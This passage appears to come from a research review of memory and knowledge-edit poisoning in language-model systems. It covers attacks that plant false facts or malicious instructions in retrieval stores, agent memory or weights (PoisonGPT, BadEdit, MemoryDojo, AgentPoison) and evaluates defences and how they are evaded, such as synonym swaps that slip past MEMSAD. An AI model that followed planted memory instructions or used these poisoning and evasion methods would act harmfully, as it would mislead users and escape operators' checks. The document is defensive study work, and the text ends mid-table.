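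Retailers and other operators often download an open retriever rather than train one. An attacker could publish an altered copy of a popular model or replace the model during an update. Someone who runs the retrieval service could tamper with the model directly.

An attacker who alters the retriever can leave the store unchanged if it already contains a passage that serves the attack. Otherwise, the attacker must also plant one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues consider both cases. For example, the retailer's store might still hold an old entry saying that customers could return Christmas purchases for 90 days, and an altered retriever could put that entry first for ordinary questions about returns. A manager who read every entry would find nothing false and no sign of a recent change.

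Among edit stores, this threat applies most directly to MeLLo, which finds its entries with a retrieval model. SERAC's scope classifier is a separate small model that an attacker could tamper with similarly. GRACE compares activations from the base model, so an attacker would have to alter the codebook or the base weights.

### Entries that don't need to match the question

Some agent memories supply text that the search did not select. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) traced planted instructions through five memory systems to see when they resurfaced. In each run, the agent carried out a series of ordinary tasks, each in a new session. During one task, usually the first, it read a tool result, such as an email, that contained a malicious instruction. After that, the instruction could reach the agent only through its memory. The attacker's goals included getting the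 agent to send an email, transfer $10 and recommend a particular hotel.

The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on runs that stayed within one kind of work, such as banking or travel. "Retrieved" is the percentage of later tasks for which the memory supplied at least part of the instruction, and "followed" is the percentage in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. In each cell, the first number is for a plainly written instruction, and the second is for one that another model refined for that memory system by trial and error.

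| Memory system | Retrieved | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8 / 93.4 | 21.0 / 44.0 |
| Graphiti | 33.4 / 30.6 | 7.8 / 9.3 |
| Letta | 64.9 / 72.2 | 15.3 / 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 56.7 / 71.7 | 7.9 / 21.0 |
| Memora | 86.2 / 92.8 | 20.4 / 29.8 |

In every system except Mem0, at least 95% of attempts stored the instruction, so most of the differences between systems arose after storage. Graphiti stores a full record of each session but retrieves short facts that it has extracted from the record. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the stored record contained the instruction word for word, but the facts that reached the agent omitted it.

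For A-MEM, refining the instruction hardly changed retrieval but doubled how often the agent followed it. How often the agent follows the instruction also depends on the model. With GLM-5.3 Flash, Letta supplied the refined instruction in every later task, but the agent followed it in only 15% of them.

In Memora, an entry can reach the prompt without matching the question, because the system links each extracted fact to the sessions it came from and can add those sessions too. In one example, a search returned 12 facts, none of which contained the planted instruction. Memora then added seven linked sessions, including the poisoned one, which was linked to a harmless fact. A filter that checked only the direct search results would have missed it.

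Alongside its searchable records, Letta keeps blocks of core memory that go into every prompt. In one run, the instruction entered such a block after the first session and was still at the top of the agent's memory before session 20. An operator with only a few dozen corrections might similarly paste all of them into every prompt. An attacker would then have no scope decision to manipulate, but a poisoned entry would be present for every question.

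As with MINJA, the rates at which agents followed these instructions are weak evidence about false facts. The routes by which the text came back are more relevant because they don't depend on whether the text is an instruction or a fact.

### How long an entry lasts

Yang and colleagues also ran sequences of up to 60 tasks that mixed four kinds of work. With A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora, the agent followed the refined instruction less often as more sessions passed. With Letta, the rate stayed at around 15% of tasks, even after more than 30 sessions, probably because of its always-visible blocks.

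That persistence depended on the instruction getting into a block. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memories with about 48 harmless conversations, Letta supplied the instruction in 7.9% of later tasks, down from 55.7%, and the agent never followed it. They suggest that the earlier content influenced what Letta moved into its core memory. Memora's retrieval rate fell less, from 74.4% to 44.2%, and the agent still did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45% of its runs.

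Planting the instruction halfway through a run, rather than in the first session, also affected the systems differently. The share of later tasks in which the agent followed it fell from 46.3% to 6.7% for Letta but rose slightly for Mem0, from 21.0% to 25.0%. A well-filled memory therefore protects some designs much better than others.

The memory system could also copy the instruction. When an agent followed it, the system saved a record of what the agent had done, and that record could carry the instruction into later sessions. In A-MEM, 63% of the later tasks that retrieved the refined instruction retrieved at least one such copy, sometimes without the original.

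A store that only people write to doesn't copy its own entries in this way. But if the retailer's staff draft new corrections with an assistant that consults the existing ones, the false 90-day figure could end up in an entry about sale items or gift receipts. A manager who later deleted the original entry would also have to find any copies.

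## How does the attack surface differ from that of edited weights?

An attacker could also plant the 90-day answer in the base weights, using a method such as ROME. The assistant would then give that answer without any entry in a store or extra line in the prompt. But the attacker would need a copy of the weights and a way to get the retailer to run the altered version, and a customer typing into a chat window has neither.

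The table compares weight edits with three external designs. Side parameters are the added matrices in methods such as WISE and MEMOIR.

| | Text store | Learned vectors or side parameters | In-context edit | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | Write access, or a way to turn text into an entry | Write access to the added component, or a way to submit false corrections | Control of some text in the prompt | A copy of the weights, and a way to get the altered copy into use |
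| Cost per false fact | About one sentence | A short training run | One sentence per prompt, sometimes with demonstrations | Seconds of computing on a small model |
| Who gets the false answer | Users of that store who ask a matching question | Users of the system with that component | Users whose prompts contain the text | Anyone who uses the altered copy and asks about the fact |
| Travels with a copied model | No | Only if someone copies the component too | No | Yes |
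| What a reader can inspect | Every entry, as text | Numbers, perhaps with notes | The prompt, if the operator logs it | Numbers, ideally beside the original weights |
| What removal requires | Deleting the entry and any copies | Deleting a key (GRACE) or retraining (WISE) | Taking out the text | Reloading clean weights, or attempting a reversal |
| Side effects on unrelated answers | Few, if the scope decision works | Few in tests | Many with IKE | Many with ROME and MEMIT |

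### Access and cost

An ordinary customer may be able to plant a text entry if the system turns messages into entries. Learned vectors require training, but the attacker doesn't always have to do the training. If the retailer trains GRACE on corrections that users submit, the retailer's software turns an attacker's false correction into a key and a value. An in-context edit works only while its text is in the prompt, so the attacker must keep inserting the text or get it into a store.

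Planting false entries takes little effort because each is short and the attacker may need only one. *PoisonedRAG* planted five texts per question, but *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) limits the attacker to one per programming task. The attacker plants insecure examples in a collection that a coding assistant searches, knowing roughly what users will ask for but not how they will word it.

Weight edits are also quick and easy to make. *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. MEND first trains a helper network to predict weight changes, and can then edit ten facts in under 7 seconds. MEMIT, an extension of ROME that edits many facts at once, takes almost 170 seconds but needs no helper network. Free software libraries include working examples of such methods, so an attacker needs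 little skill.

Their comparison lists 33 examples per fact for IKE and one for ROME. The 33 examples suggest that in-context editing needs more text than it always does, because Chen and colleagues got most of their models to give false answers with a single sentence.

### Edited models on public hubs

The hard part of an attack through edited weights is getting other people to use the altered model. Youssef and colleagues argue that public model hubs such as Hugging Face make this easier than it should be, because anyone can download an open model, change it and upload the result. In their example, an attacker trains a model to summarise news, adds a few false facts and publishes it as a better summariser. The model may really summarise better, and the hub doesn't check whether the claimed training accounts for every change.

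A weight edit, such as ROME's change to a single matrix, adds no parameters and doesn't slow the model down. A downloaded model with a GRACE codebook, however, would have an extra component that a careful user could notice. Model hubs scan for malicious files, but *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that these scanners and safer file formats address code that runs when a model loads, not what the model does afterwards.

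In an early demonstration called *PoisonGPT*, described in July 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of Mithril Security used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They then uploaded the model under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two disclosed what they had done. According to press coverage in the AI Incident Database, the company had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but had not mentioned the upload.

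The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence of stealth, since the benchmark doesn't cover moon landings. Mithril Security was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) used weight editing to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that produces the attacker's output when a trigger such as "cf" appears in the input. They needed 15 example texts and about 120 seconds. The trigger worked nearly every time, even after further training. Ordinary fine-tuning on 15 poisoned examples worked 74% of the time and cut GPT2-XL's score on an unrelated question-answering test by about 25%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the *BadEdit* tests mainly covered classification,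 fact editing and the sentiment of replies, so the attack's effect on more complex writing is unknown.

Youssef and colleagues answer three objections to their argument. One is that editing damages models too much to be useful to an attacker. They reply that improved versions of ROME avoid the worst failures, and that other kinds of editing so far seem free of these side effects. Another objection is that most people use proprietary models. They point to journalists and organisations that run open models to keep their data private, and to employees with access to proprietary weights.

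The remaining objection is that unedited models already produce bias and misinformation. One reply is that existing checks look for broad patterns, which a single targeted edit may not produce. This seems right for one false fact but less convincing for biased edits, since a single ROME edit raised Llama-3-8B's bias on many topics.

They rate people who read AI-written text without knowing which model produced it as the most vulnerable group. They base this rating on judgement rather than measurement, but an edited model can clearly reach far more people than one company's edit store.

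A weight edit is a poor choice for the retailer's attacker, though. Few people outside the retailer ask about its return window, so the attacker would have to get this company to choose the altered model. Even then, the 14-day entry in the store would probably override the false 90-day figure in the weights, because current models usually follow the prompt. Weight edits are better suited to false claims about topics many people ask about, such as vaccines.

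### What a reader can inspect

A manager can read an entire text store, but she must know the real policy to recognise the 90-day entry as false. She can read in-context edits in the same way if complete prompts are logged, but the customer sees neither the store nor the log.

A GRACE codebook is harder to check. Even if the software keeps a readable note beside each key and value, an attacker with direct access could leave "14 days" in the note and change the value so that the assistant answers "90 days". Staff would have to ask the assistant the question to find the mismatch.

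Researchers can partly recover the content of an edit from the edited weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained parts of a model on 600 matrices, each with one known edit, to name the edit's new object from the edited matrix alone. Accuracy on other matrices ranged from 89% for Qwen2.5-7B to more than 99% for GPT2-XL, and it was at least 85% for types of fact that did not appear in the training set.

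This method needs neither the original weights nor the question, but it recovers only part of the fact. An inspector might learn that someone had inserted "Yuri Gagarin" without learning that the edit was about the moon. The main tests also used only one edit per model.

Comparing the weights with the originals can give more direct evidence. ROME makes a low-rank change to its matrix, meaning that a few directions account for the whole change. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the low-rank edits it tested could remain visible when reference weights were available, but does not claim this for all such edits. The comparison would probably be harder for the fake news summariser, because its genuine training also changes many weights.

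### What removal requires

Once someone finds a false text entry, deleting it is easy unless the system has copied it elsewhere. In GRACE, staff can delete the poisoned key. But if the attacker added that key through the normal editing routine, the routine may have shrunk the genuine key's radius, and deleting the poisoned key wouldn't restore that radius. With WISE, staff would have to retrain the side memory without the false correction.

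Deleting the text of an in-context edit usually removes the edit, but this doesn't help when someone else alters a user's prompts on the way to a remote model. Youssef and colleagues describe a countermeasure that adds specially trained tokens to restore the model's unedited answers, but it requires access to the model.

For weight edits, the simplest remedy is to reload a clean copy of the model and redo the honest edits. Without a clean copy, the operator must try to reverse the false ones. The tracing study by Youssef and colleagues splits an edited matrix into components, ordered by size, and removes the largest, where edits tend to be concentrated. At best, this restored the original answer for about 94% of edits on GPT2-XL, 80% on GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, and 63% on Qwen2.5-7B. With the best setting on Qwen, about a quarter of the edits still worked.

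This treatment also removes honest edits. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to undo only chosen edits by weakening particular entries within the largest components. They made 100 edits to Llama-3-8B and then reversed 50. For edits made with ROME, the next word matched the original model's for 76% of the reversed facts and was unchanged by the reversal for 84% of the others. For MEMIT, the figures were 59% and 55%.

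Editing the 50 facts back did as well as the selective method on the reversed facts and better on the others, at 91% for ROME and 77% for MEMIT. The selective method often did better on a second dataset. Both approaches require the operator to know which facts to reverse.

Further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor from a model's weights. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested agents with a backdoor planted by poisoned fine-tuning rather than by a weight edit. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time after training on thousands of clean examples.

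### Side effects on unrelated answers

Mao and colleagues found that ROME preserved only 41% to 50% of unrelated answers on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and MEMIT preserved 37% to 44%. On Llama-3-8B, WISE preserved all of them, and IKE preserved more than ROME but not all. These results weaken the claim that weight edits are stealthy, at least when the operator can compare many answers with the original model's, but an operator who runs only general benchmarks may still miss the edits.

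A text entry normally has side effects only when the scope decision applies it to the wrong question. IKE did worse partly because its prompt included the false fact and demonstrations even for unrelated questions.

### Who can find out what was edited

Anyone who can read a text store can read its corrections. This matters when an entry contains something private, such as an unpublished policy or a customer's details. Weight edits can also leak information, even though they leave only changed numbers. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) recovered edited subjects and prompts from those changes.

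In their main setting, the attacker has the weights from before and after the edit, knows the editing method, and has lists of possible subjects and prompts that include the true ones. The attacker might want to recover a person's phone number that a developer edited out of an open model. The old version still contains the number, and the edit reveals which subject and prompt to try.

For MEMIT, the change to a weight matrix is

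ΔW = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

K contains one column for each edited fact, taken from the model's activation at the end of the subject's name. R contains the changes needed to produce the new answers, and C summarises activations on ordinary text. Multiplying ΔW by C gives a matrix in which each row is a linear combination of the columns of K. The attacker can therefore recover the space that the edited subjects' activations span without knowing R.

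The attacker then runs each candidate name through the old model and measures how much of its activation k lies in that space:

score = |Vᵀk| / |k|

Here V contains perpendicular unit vectors that span the space. A score near 1 suggests that the name belongs to an edited subject. The surrounding sentence has little effect on the activation, so the attacker doesn't need the original prompt. To find that prompt, the attacker tries each candidate and looks for the largest relative fall in uncertainty about the next word. This works because an edited model is unusually confident about the edited fact.

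The method recovered 93% to 100% of subjects across three models, two datasets and batches of 10 to 100 edits. The edits were made with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, a variant designed to protect knowledge outside the edit. Prompts were harder to recover. For MEMIT on CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false edits, the true prompt ranked first 35% to 57% of the time and in the top 20 at least 94% of the time. On the question-based dataset zsRE, it ranked first 4% to 40% of the time.

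With 100 edits, the attacker's first guess at the original answer was correct 32% to 35% of the time on CounterFact and 7% to 28% on zsRE. These rates would be lower if the attacker's lists did not contain the true subject and prompt. An attacker who could compare only the two models' output probabilities also did worse on large batches, recovering 68% of subjects after 100 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B.

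Sun and colleagues propose a defence that mixes activations from unrelated subjects into the update. Without it, the 100 subjects edited with MEMIT had an average rank of 51 in the attack's results. A perfect attack would give 50.5, so the edits were almost completely exposed. The defence raised the average rank to 394 with almost no loss of edit success. A stronger setting hid the subjects better but cut AlphaEdit's edit success to 46%.

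An auditor could use the same method to check what a publisher had changed, so the defence would also help an attacker hide a false edit. Learned vectors may leak in a similar way, since someone with a GRACE codebook and the base model could compare candidate questions with the stored keys.

### Using weight edits and a store together

A retailer might make some corrections in the weights and keep others in an external edit store. Anand (September 2026) reported in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* that making many weight edits can change how a model treats retrieved documents, even on facts that nobody edited.

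Anand measured which answer a model favours when a document contradicts its memory:

M = log P(document's answer) − log P(remembered answer)

A positive M means the model favours the document. Before editing, M varied widely between facts. Its spread across 174 unedited facts fell by 38% after 1,000 MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-7B, and by 36% after 1,000 edits with a cautious version of LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights. In both cases, the model had become less able to tell which facts it should trust the document on.

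The LoRA model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, didn't change. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on how the model handled evidence. Much larger random changes, which cut the MMLU score from 62.75% to 37.25%, still did slightly less harm to this ability than MEMIT did. General damage to the model therefore doesn't seem to explain the result.

Anand then gave each model three documents per question, one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 45.4% after MEMIT and 47.1% after LoRA. Real systems will often retrieve less conflicting material, so the loss would probably be smaller in ordinary use. On Mistral-7B, changing only the order of the edits made the size of the effect vary more than threefold. The main tests used deliberately false edits, and accurate corrections might have a different effect.

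MEMIT edits also moved the typical answer towards the document, which would make a poisoned entry more likely to succeed. LoRA edits moved it towards the model's memory, so the assistant might ignore the genuine 14-day entry. Checking the edited facts and a few unrelated answers wouldn't reveal either problem. A retailer that edits weights in bulk should retest how the assistant handles conflicting entries after each batch.

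A few edits may be harmless in this respect, but large batches can do worse damage. After 1,000 edits, three of the five model-method combinations that Anand tested fell to chance on MMLU, while edit success stayed at 100%.

### Are external stores safer?

The difference depends on what the attacker can access. A customer can't change the base weights but may be able to plant an entry in the retailer's text store. A dishonest model publisher can't reach that store, so it would have to change the weights. An employee with access to both would find the text store easier to change, but would leave a sentence that a colleague could read.

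An edit store also doesn't remove the risk from altered weights, because the retailer still needs a base model and may download it from a public hub. The store gives attackers a second place to plant a false answer, although genuine entries may override some false facts in the weights.

The store is also exposed for longer. When the retailer installs the model, it can record a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the model file. Any later tampering would change the hash, although this check won't reveal an edit made before the download. Normal corrections change a store too, so a changed hash wouldn't distinguish them from an attack. The store remains exposed for as long as staff or software can add entries, and its safety depends on who approves them (see "Who should be able to write, approve and use entries?").

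External storage is hardest to justify for learned vectors, because their write path is open and nobody can read their contents. The retailer could keep the original sentence for every correction in a separate, protected list and rebuild the codebook from it. Rebuilding would remove values that an attacker had altered directly, but if the list contained a false 90-day sentence, every rebuild would add it to the codebook again.

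## Can a poisoned edit be recognised from its text or from the model's answers?

A developer who uses a language model through someone else's service sees the answer but not the full prompt. If an intermediary has added a false sentence to the prompt, the developer has only the answer as evidence. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried to detect in-context edits from the answer alone and then undo them.

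### Detecting an edit from the answer

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some commercial services return the ten highest probabilities along with the text. Youssef and colleagues fed those ten numbers to logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to estimate how likely it was that the prompt contained an edit. They expected edits to affect these probabilities because earlier work had found that weight edits make a model more certain of its answers.

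They took 2,000 false facts from CounterFact and made two prompts for each. One had an IKE edit with its demonstrations, followed by a question, and the other had only the question. They trained the classifier on half of the 4,000 prompts and tested it on the other half.

In the table, precision is the percentage of flagged prompts that contained an edit, recall is the percentage of edits that the classifier flagged, and F1 combines the two. The false alarm rate isn't in the paper but can be calculated from the other figures, because the test set had equal numbers of edited and unedited prompts.

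| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 88.3 | 84.7 | 86.5 | 11 |
| GPT-J | 82.7 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.2 | 86.1 | 83.0 | 21 |

These false alarm rates would be a serious problem in practice, where most prompts contain no malicious edit. Suppose an intermediary tampers with 1 in 100 prompts sent to Llama-3.1-8B. Out of 10,000 prompts, the classifier would flag about 86 of the 100 tampered ones and about 2,100 of the others, so about 96% of its warnings would be false.

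The method also requires the answer to be the next token, as in the test prompts. The retailer's assistant writes full sentences, so the first token might be "You" or "Our", and its probabilities would reveal little about the number of days. Customers in a chat window also don't see probabilities.

### Edits or long prompts?

The classifier may be detecting any added context rather than edits specifically. In a separate analysis of GPT2-XL, the edited prompts averaged 877 tokens, while the bare questions averaged 8. The edited prompts also contained dozens of worked examples in the same format, which could make a model more certain of its answer even if every fact in them were true.

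A fairer test would compare false edits with equally long prompts that contain true facts or harmless passages. Almost every real assistant adds text to the user's question, such as instructions, retrieved documents or earlier messages, so a classifier that reacts to added text would flag nearly all of these prompts.

Even a classifier that detected only edits could not tell whether an edit was malicious. It would flag the retailer's genuine 14-day correction as readily as the attacker's 90-day edit, because both make the model give an answer it didn't learn in training. The classifier might still help a user who wants to know whether anyone has changed the model's answer, but it would not help the retailer, which makes such changes on purpose.

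An attacker could also use a kind of edit that the detector wasn't trained on. Mao and colleagues trained similar classifiers for *EditRisk-Bench*, which also detected IKE from output probabilities in a test on GPT2-XL. They report that such detectors need training for each editing method and don't generalise well to unseen ones, but they give no figures for the drop. A detector trained on IKE's long prompts might miss the single false sentence that Chen and colleagues used.

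### Undoing an edit

Youssef and colleagues also tried to make the model ignore an edit. Their method places one or more "reversal tokens" between the edit and the question. Each token is a vector that training adjusts while the model's own parameters stay fixed. The training minimises this loss:

L = KL[P_r || P_o] + KL[P_n || P_o]

Each P is the model's set of probabilities for the next token, given a different prompt:

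- P_o comes from the question alone, so it represents the original, unedited answer.
- P_r comes from the edit, then the reversal token, then the question.
- P_n comes from the reversal token and the question, with no edit.

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The first term therefore trains the token to cancel the edit, and the second trains it to leave normal answers unchanged. For the retailer's assistant, a perfect token would restore the 30-day answer despite a 90-day edit, and change nothing if there was no edit.

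A user can't type a trained vector, so Youssef and colleagues also searched for tokens in the model's vocabulary that would have the same effect. They trained a vector that stayed close to the vocabulary and then picked the best of its ten nearest tokens.

The table shows the percentage of edited prompts for which the model gave its original answer. The figures for both kinds of reversal token are averages over tests with one to ten tokens. The last column shows how many answers to unedited prompts the trained vectors changed.

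| Model | No reversal token | Trained vectors | Vocabulary tokens | Normal answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.9 | 66.7 | 38.3 | 15.7 |
| GPT-J | 2.2 | 80.8 | 42.9 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6 | 83.7 | 0.6 | 8.5 |

A single trained vector restored 82% of answers on Llama-3.1-8B, but results on GPT2-XL varied widely between training runs. Vocabulary tokens didn't restore answers on Llama, and they changed 24% to 30% of normal answers across the three models. On the two older models, the successful ones usually included the special start-of-text token, which makes sense because it marks the start of a new context. Adding that token by hand on Llama didn't help.

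Youssef and colleagues suggest using reversal tokens only when the classifier flags a possible edit. On Llama-3.1-8B, this would restore about 72% of edited answers and change about 2% of normal ones, if the two tools' errors are independent.

But the trained vectors work only for someone with full access to the model, and that person can usually read the prompt and delete the edit. In the tests, the edit always came before the reversal token. An intermediary who controls the prompt could instead put the false sentence after the question, or repeat it there. Mao and colleagues also tested reversal and found that recovery was partial and unstable.

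Reversal also restores the model's old answer, whether or not it was correct. A customer who used reversal on the retailer's assistant would get 30 days instead of 90, and both are wrong. The retailer's published policy would help that customer more than either tool.

### Entries that are unusually close to users' questions

An operator has more information than a user, because the operator can read each entry before it enters the store. Gowda designed MEMSAD to check entries at this point. A poisoned entry must be similar to users' questions to be retrieved, so MEMSAD flags entries that are suspiciously similar to those questions.

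MEMSAD compares the vector of each candidate entry c with the vectors of recent questions H. The basic anomaly score is the highest cosine similarity it finds:

s(c; H) = max over q in H of cos(E(c), E(q))

It calculates the same score for a sample of harmless entries, takes their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and rejects the new entry if

s(c; H) > μ + κσ

Gowda set κ to 2. The version used in the experiments averages the highest similarity with the mean similarity to all recent questions, which helps it detect entries written to match many questions at once.

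The tests used a memory of 1,000 synthetic entries and versions of three attacks covered earlier. Each attack had only 5 to 15 planted entries, so the percentages are rough. The last column shows results for an attacker who knew the detector's settings and replaced about four or five words per entry with synonyms.

| Attack | Poisoned entries caught | Harmless entries flagged | Poisoned entries that evaded detection after synonym swaps |
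|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| MINJA | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| InjecMEM | 20 | 0 | 100 |

MEMSAD caught every AgentPoison entry when Gowda calibrated it for questions containing the trigger, but an operator wouldn't normally know the trigger. Its detection rate for MINJA ranged from 40% to 100% across the paper's tests, depending on the calibration and the number of planted entries.

The low false alarm rate is a strength, and in a larger check Gowda estimated that it was at most 0.4%. But the synthetic entries covered topics such as reminders, calendar events and preferences, so few would have closely resembled a user's question.

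Gowda also proves that, with the basic score, any small continuous change to an entry's vector that makes it less suspicious also lowers its search rank, which the attacker needs to keep high. The proof does not cover word changes, which move the vector in discrete steps. The synonym swaps lowered similarity by only 0.01 to 0.02, which was enough to get most entries past the detector without reducing how often the system retrieved them. An extended version of the detector that also compares letter patterns detected 40% of the altered InjecMEM entries.

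The paper's abstract reports perfect detection with no false alarms for a combination of defences that includes a watermark, a hidden statistical mark that the operator's software adds to every legitimate entry. The software rejects entries without the mark. The watermark alone also scored perfectly in the simulation, so MEMSAD wasn't needed for that result. A watermark shows only that an entry came through the operator's software, and the entry's content could still be false. Gowda notes that the watermark fails when an agent saves text without using that software.

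MEMSAD is a poor fit for an edit store because legitimate corrections must also match users' questions. Suppose harmless entries have a mean score of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.08, which puts the threshold at 0.76. If the 14-day entry scores 0.82 and the 90-day entry 0.85, MEMSAD rejects both. Only a threshold between those two scores would separate them, and a slight change in wording could reverse their order.

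Rewriting an entry before storing it can stop some attacks without detecting them. When Gowda tested AgentPoison on Mem0, which uses a language model to rewrite text for storage, the system never retrieved the planted entries, probably because rewriting breaks up the carefully chosen trigger. Rewriting would not remove a false return window, because a good rewrite preserves what the entry claims.

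### Agreement among entries

Another approach is to check what the model would do with each entry. A-MemGuard has the model reason separately from each entry retrieved for a question. It then checks whether the resulting lines of reasoning agree with each other and with the question, and removes entries that lead to unsafe reasoning.

Comparing the retrieved entries could work when one poisoned entry appears among several genuine ones. It is much less likely to work when most of them are poisoned, as often happened in the original AgentPoison tests. In the retailer's store, the comparison might be between one 14-day entry and one 90-day entry, with nothing to show which is right. If the attacker plants a second 90-day entry, most of the entries will support the false answer.

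The conflict could still be useful as a warning to staff. But a legitimate correction also conflicts with the entry it replaces, so a person would need to settle each case.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, compared A-MemGuard with their own defence, so they have an interest in the result. They ran the AgentPoison attack on agents answering StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. The table gives averages calculated from the paper's separate results for four models. "Poison retrieved" is the percentage of searches that returned a poisoned entry after filtering, and "poison followed" is how often a retrieved poisoned entry influenced the agent.

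| Defence | Poison retrieved | Poison followed | Wrong final answers | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 72.8 | 55.9 | 23.1 |
| A-MemGuard | 30.5 | 61.2 | 31.6 | 78.1 |
| Language model as auditor | 33.1 | 40.5 | 42.1 | 29.1 |
| Small text classifier | 46.1 | 76.8 | 31.6 | 22.2 |
| MIND | 19.6 | 33.9 | 31.3 | 23.1 |

A-MemGuard removed about a third of the poisoned retrievals but more than tripled the time per question, because it runs the model again for each entry.

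### Departures from the user's intent

MIND is designed to detect entries that divert an agent from the user's request. Liu and colleagues found that an agent's attention to the original question declines as a task goes on, and declines faster when poisoned entries are present.

For each retrieved entry, MIND has an 8-billion-parameter Llama model read the original question and then the agent's work so far with the entry included. It takes a vector from inside the model for each and joins the two. A small network then compresses the result, following a principle called the information bottleneck:

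minimise I(Z; X) − α · I(Z; Y)

X is the joined vector, Z is its compressed version, and Y is the label "harmless" or "poisoned". I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The network is trained to discard as much of X as possible while keeping what helps predict Y, and α sets the balance between these two goals. A classifier then draws several boundaries through the compressed space, and an entry passes only if it falls on the harmless side of all of them.

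MIND removed more poison than any other defence in the StrategyQA tests, and took no extra time on average. But its final answers were hardly better than those of the small text classifier, which removed almost none of the poison. The count of wrong final answers includes ordinary mistakes, so it is unclear how much of MIND's improvement came from removing poison.

Liu and colleagues also tested MINJA on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. MIND cut the share of attack questions that planted a record from 49.7% to 4.3%, but a general auditor cut it to 1.2% and a monitor that reads only users' requests cut it to 0.5%. MIND still had the lowest average share of wrong answers, at 20.4%, compared with 22.1% for the request monitor and 30.9% with no defence.

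Liu and colleagues report no false alarm rate, but one of their results suggests that filtering can make answers less accurate. On Qwen3-8B, MINJA planted a record only 3% of the time without a defence. Adding MIND raised the share of wrong answers from 17.7% to 21.1%, and every other defence raised it too. The filters had few successful attacks to stop, so they may mostly have removed useful entries.

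MIND also used a different decision threshold for each of the two sets of questions, so an operator with another kind of task would need labelled examples to choose a threshold. Liu and colleagues trained MIND on AgentPoison attacks and tested it with new triggers and with MINJA, which is a fair test of unfamiliar attacks. They did not test it against an attacker who knew about MIND and wrote entries to evade it.

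In one of their examples, a planted entry tells the agent to reverse its answer or say "I don't know" when a trigger appears, which clearly departs from the user's question. But the retailer's 90-day entry gives a direct and relevant answer to a customer who asks about the return window, so MIND has no departure from the customer's intent to detect.

Filtering is also less useful for an edit store when the model's own knowledge is out of date. In another example, MIND removed the poisoned entries and left only irrelevant passages about hair and onions, so the agent correctly answered from general knowledge that the US Capitol is near the White House. If a filter removed every entry about returns, the retailer's assistant would give the model's outdated answer of 30 days.

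### Trust scores

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, published in January 2026, tested a defence that gives every entry a trust score between 0 and 1. The tests used MINJA-style attacks that swap patients' records.

A first layer scans each request for suspicious phrases and can use a language model to judge it. The software then checks the agent's output for dangerous code, relevance to the question and agreement with the known correct answer. It can also rerun the code in an isolated environment. Only entries that score high enough enter the memory.

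The system runs a second check when the agent retrieves entries. Scores fall as entries age, and the system ignores any entry whose score is below a threshold. It also blocks wording typical of the attack, such as instructions to use one patient instead of another.

The defence gave opposite results in two runs of 101 attack questions. With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, it rejected all 23 candidate entries, none of which scored above 0.4. This kept out any poison but left the agent with no memory to use.

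With Gemini 2.0 Flash in both roles, the defence accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave each the maximum trust score of 1.0. Of those 82, 54 were poisoned. The check at retrieval would not have removed any of the 54, because their trust scores were so high. They even contained "Knowledge:", which was on the first layer's list of suspicious phrases.

Changing the threshold would not have fixed the Gemini run, because the poisoned and harmless entries that the defence accepted had identical scores. The study concludes that the defence measured the model's confidence rather than safety. The test conditions were also favourable, because the defence could compare answers with the dataset's correct answers, which a deployed system rarely has.

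Lowering trust with age could even help the retailer's attacker. The 14-day correction remains true until the policy changes again, but its trust score would fall every month, so a newly planted 90-day entry would start with a higher score.

### A store that already holds genuine entries

The same study found that legitimate entries can protect a memory without any filter. The researchers ran the MINJA attack on one pair of patients, asking how long the victim had last stayed in intensive care. When the memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. After they added six legitimate entries, two of them about the same patient, success fell to about 7% and 0%.

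The two models were resistant for different reasons. With GPT-4o-mini, the malicious instruction reached the prompt only 27% of the time, because genuine entries took its place. With Llama, the instruction almost always reached the prompt, but the model followed the genuine examples instead. Increasing the attack messages from two to four made little difference.

The protection weakened when the agent retrieved more entries per question. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, with four attack messages and the six genuine entries present.

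| Entries retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
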